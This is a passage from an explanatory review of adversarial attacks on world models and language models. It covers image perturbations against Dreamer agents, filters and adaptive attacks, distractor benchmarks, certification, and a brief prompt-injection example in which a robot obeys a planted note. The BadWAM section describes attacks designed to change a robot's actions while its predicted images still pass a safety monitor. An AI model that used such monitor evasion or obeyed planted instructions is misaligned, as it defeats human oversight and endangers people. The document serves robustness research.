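The attacker knew all the agent's weights and altered every image to do one of five things: push the actor's choices away from normal, make them more random, lower the critic's estimate, move the internal state away from what it would have been, or widen the gap between the predicted state and the corrected one. The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents on average. Each figure is the average score over a range of attack sizes, as a share of the maximum.

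| Aim of the attack | Robot-arm tasks | Balance and movement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Push actions away from normal | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Make actions more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower the critic's estimate | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Move the internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Separate predicted and corrected states | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Random noise of the same size did little harm, so these agents can cope with poor images in general but fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the critic's estimate was the most damaging attack in 32 cases and making actions more random in 28. The two attacks on the internal state and its dynamics were each the most damaging in only four.

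The attack on the critic succeeded even though a Dreamer agent doesn't normally consult its critic when it acts, probably because the actor and the critic share the same internal state. An image that makes the critic expect little reward puts the agent into a state that resembles failure, and the actor then responds to that state. We therefore can't tell which part of the agent is at fault from which part the attack targeted. These results also don't show that the agents' transition functions are wrong, since the agents may only be mistaken about the present state, like the robot at the waxed table.

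An attacker may not need the target's weights. On one reaching task, Zhang and colleagues made altered images for one agent and showed them to the other three, whose average scores fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

### Early and occasional attacks

On four of the balance and movement tasks, the researchers also limited which images the attacker could alter. The table shows R2-Dreamer's average score over the five attacks, with random noise for comparison.

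| Images altered | Random noise | Average of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| First half of the task | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Every second image | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Second half of the task | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Every fourth image | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Every sixth image | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Three of these attacks altered half the images, and the early one did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. That is plausible, but the early attack also leaves the simulated body in a worse position. A walker that falls near the start has longer to lose points, even if its memory fully recovers a moment later. To separate the two explanations, researchers could stop the attack, replace the agent's memory with one formed from clean images of the same situation, and see whether the agent recovers faster.

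Altering every fourth image had barely more effect than random noise. This fits the simple equation with *a* below 1, where a few clean images remove most of the error before the next attack.

### Filters and attackers who expect them

An obvious defence is to clean up each image before the agent sees it. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it) and added random noise. They measured how much of the lost score each filter restored:

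recovery = (score with filter − score under attack) / (score without attack − score under attack)

A recovery of 1 means the filter undid all the damage, and a negative value means it made things worse. Compression and the median filter recovered part of the loss when the attacker ignored them. They recovered less against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the filter and designs changes to the input that will get through it. Added noise recovered little in either case and sometimes made things worse.

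Filters helped most when the agent had to slide a plate, which remains recognizable in a blurred picture. They helped least when it had to balance a pole on a cart, probably because they blurred the thin pole along with the attack.

As with KataGo's defences, a filter that works against today's attack may fail against one designed to evade it. An undefended agent can also look robust if the attacker is weak. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attack and its settings. It starts with settings that worked against similar agents, tests them and revises them after each round. On 20 control tasks, it caused an average normalized drop in reward of 0.68, compared with 0.35 for randomly chosen settings. On 26 Atari games, it did about twice as much damage as the better of two other search methods.

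The program took about twice as long as random search on the control tasks. The settings also included the size of the change to each image, so the program may have done better partly by choosing larger changes. Guo and colleagues state that they aim to find strong attacks, not to certify robustness.

### A right prediction and a wrong action

When a robot does the wrong thing after an attack, its representation of the world may be wrong, or it may be right but fail to control the robot's actions. Researchers can study the difference with world-action models, which predict both the robot's next movements and what its cameras will see. Some developers hope to add a monitor that stops the robot if the predicted images show an accident.

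In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) looked for attacks that would get past such a monitor. Their attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range and see the model's outputs, but not its weights. One version of the attack aimed only to change the movements, while another also tried to keep the predicted images normal. The table gives success rates on 40 simulated tasks.

| Model | No attack | Random noise | Attack on movements | Attack that also protects predicted images |
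|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts images and movements together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts images first, then movements | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

Li and colleagues describe the result as models that "dream right but act wrong". The evidence for this is weaker than the phrase suggests. Random noise alone accounts for most of the lost success, about 27 of the 35 points for the first model and 23 of the 31 for the second. Protecting the predicted images reduced their average distance from normal only slightly, from 14.01 to 13.04. The individual runs support the claim better. Movements shifted further from normal in failed runs than in successful ones, but the shifts in the predicted images overlapped between the two groups, so a monitor checking only those images would have had trouble telling the runs apart.

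Both attacks did less damage on a second set of tasks. There, the version that preserves the predicted images lowered success from 93.3% to 87.0% for the first model and from 92.9% to 76.5% for the second. The researchers tested only simulated robots. Their search took roughly 3 to 30 seconds of computing per decision, depending on the settings, which is too slow for most attacks on a moving robot.

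*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which an attack badly corrupted the predicted future but left the robot's success at its task almost unchanged. A monitor checking that prediction would learn little about what the robot is about to do. To be useful, it has to check both that the predicted images look safe and that the robot's movements would lead to them.

Video generators have no separate action to compare, so any damage shows up in the prediction. Shen, Cui and Yang (2026), in *BadWorld*, made nearly invisible changes to a single starting image. The later frames degraded or stopped following the user's controls, even though the attacker couldn't know which controls the user would choose. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) attacked generators of driving videos and reached its chosen target 55% of the time. A driving planner trained on the attacked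 videos performed about 20% worse, so attacking a generator can also harm systems trained on its output.

Generators also fail without being attacked, and an attacker could try to provoke the same failures. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) separates three kinds. The encoder may misread the first image, the model may ignore the action and show a typical future instead, or the prediction may drift into something impossible, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in the video game Pong.

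### Irrelevant details

An opponent can attack a language model by adding a sentence to its input. In the best-known test of this kind, from 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2025) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for the small model Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

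*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks were never released, so a language model wrote 945 new ones for the study. With all 945 included, accuracy again fell sharply. But many of the remarks were relevant. In one, a basketball player's three-pointers "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change his total. A second language model classified only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant, and on those the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

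This is good evidence that much of the original effect came from ambiguous questions. A person who is told that five kiwis were small may also wonder why anyone mentioned it. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points, and a language model judging the remarks may tend to approve those that language models easily ignore. A more lenient judge, which kept 36% of the remarks, gave the same result, so this bias probably doesn't fully explain it.

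Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found a statistically significant fall in only 8 of 20 models. The changed problems tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the fall in several cases.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts check six leading benchmarks. They found that frontier models now answer well-defined physics problems almost perfectly, and that the remaining gap to a perfect score came from faulty questions, answer keys and grading.

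An irrelevant detail can also lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and included the area of the laboratory floor in the question. The model correctly answered 36 joules for every floor area, but when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8.

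The study contains 155 such sets of problems, with a mathematical check that the altered detail can't affect the answer. In half of the 140 sets used to test Qwen, some change to the detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. The same was true of 23% of sets for Llama 3.1 8B, and only 25 sets affected both models. Numbers close to the answer reduced the probability most. When the right answer was a torque of 6.928 and the problem also mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, the probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000.

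Mishra and colleagues then disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, which carry information between words. On 20 strongly affected sets, this removed the drop in confidence. The misleading number therefore seems to affect the answer through only a few heads. That looks more like interference with a correct calculation than a faulty world model in which a second, unconnected torque matters, though the experiment can't settle this.

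Longer reasoning helps, but it doesn't always solve the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used maths problems in Bangla, reasoning models handled irrelevant details better than ordinary models did, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. *BanglaMATH* (2025) gives examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, both since replaced, changed their reasoning because of irrelevant details.

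*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that multimodal models trained to reason mentioned irrelevant objects in pictures more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a similar pattern inside a small reasoning model, which gave far more attention to misleading words when it answered wrongly. Neither pattern proves that the distraction caused the mistakes, since a model that is already failing to solve a problem may attend more to irrelevant details as a result.

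In nearly all these tests, the researchers wrote the distracting remarks in advance and gave every model the same ones, so the tests measured how a model copes with typical distractions. An opponent would try thousands of remarks on one model and keep the most damaging. The remarks that affected Qwen overlapped little with those that affected Llama, which suggests that the most damaging remark will differ from model to model.

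### Ignoring instructions is a different failure

Many well-known attacks on chatbots get them to disobey their instructions, for example by hiding new ones in a web page. These attacks change which instructions a model follows, so their success is weak evidence about how well it understands the world. A household robot might obey a planted note telling it to push a glass off the table even if it correctly predicts that the glass will break. Resisting such attacks doesn't show that a robot's predictions are accurate either, since it could ignore every planted note and still be wrong about where a pushed glass will stop.

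To learn something about the world model, a researcher would have to compare its predictions with and without the planted text. A note containing a false fact comes closer to an attack on the world model. If the note claims that a wet table is dry, the robot may well predict the wrong sliding distance. But a person who believed the note would make the same mistake, so the weakness is in deciding which sources to trust, and a better model of physics wouldn't fix it.

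### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a program attacks the network as it learns. For each training example, the program searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered example.

Adversarial training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training if the program takes ten steps to find each change to an input. In the 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, it raised a large image classifier's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

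The closest equivalent to adversarial training against irrelevant details is in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025). Models made steadily more errors on its arithmetic problems as the number of distractions grew, and the increase was steeper for problems with more steps. Training on hard distractions produced the most robust models, including on kinds of problem outside the training range. However, these distractions were hard in general, and nobody had searched for the ones that would cause the most errors in the model being trained. *ARB4WM* and *WMAttack* report no results for adversarial training, so they don't show how much it would help a Dreamer agent.

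### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the input can move a system's answer by more than a stated amount. It covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do.

The earlier formula for how far a glass slides gives a small example. A robot's camera measures the speed as 0.5 metres per second, the friction is known to be 0.2, and there are 15 cm of table left. If an attacker can shift the measured speed by at most 0.1, the true speed is at most 0.6 and the glass slides no more than about 9 cm, so the push is certified as safe. If the attacker can shift it by 0.3, the glass might slide 16 cm, so the push can't be certified.

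A program can apply the same method to a neural network by working out, layer by layer, the range of values each number inside it could take. The ranges soon become too wide, because the program doesn't record how the numbers are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. The program may therefore fail to certify a network even though no attack on it exists. More careful methods keep the ranges tighter, but the computation they need rises steeply with the size of the network, and researchers have mostly used them on networks far smaller than a language model.

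Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gives that answer (with p above one half) and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and is about 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is therefore about 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. R measures the size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, with values running from 0 to 1. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

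Smoothing works for a network of any size, but one answer can take thousands of runs, and the network has to perform well on noisy images. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes with a Euclidean length below 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a picture, alters each by about 0.0013. The attacks in *BadWAM* could change each value by about 24 times as much.

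Text is harder still because a word can't be changed by a small amount. The permitted changes have to be a list, such as every possible extra sentence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, far too many to check one by one.

Errors can also grow over a long forecast, because each step can enlarge the error from the previous one. If a certificate shows that a step multiplies an error by at most L, the error after n steps is at most Lⁿ times the original. With L = 1.5, an error of 1 mm could grow to 5.8 cm after 10 steps and more than 3 metres after 20, a bound too loose to be useful for objects on a kitchen table. With L below 1, the bound shrinks at every step, and a forecast of any length can be certified. An L below 1 is realistic for a glass sliding to a halt, but not for one teetering on the edge, where a tiny difference decides whether it falls.

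None of these studies of attacks on world models provides a certificate. *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* describes certifying an agent's defensive limits, but this consists of measuring them with attacks. A certificate for a general model's forecast of a busy kitchen would have to deal with a huge network, many kinds of input and a long chain of steps, each a serious obstacle by itself.

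Even then, it would prove only that the answer is stable, since a robot that gave the same wrong answer for every push would also pass.
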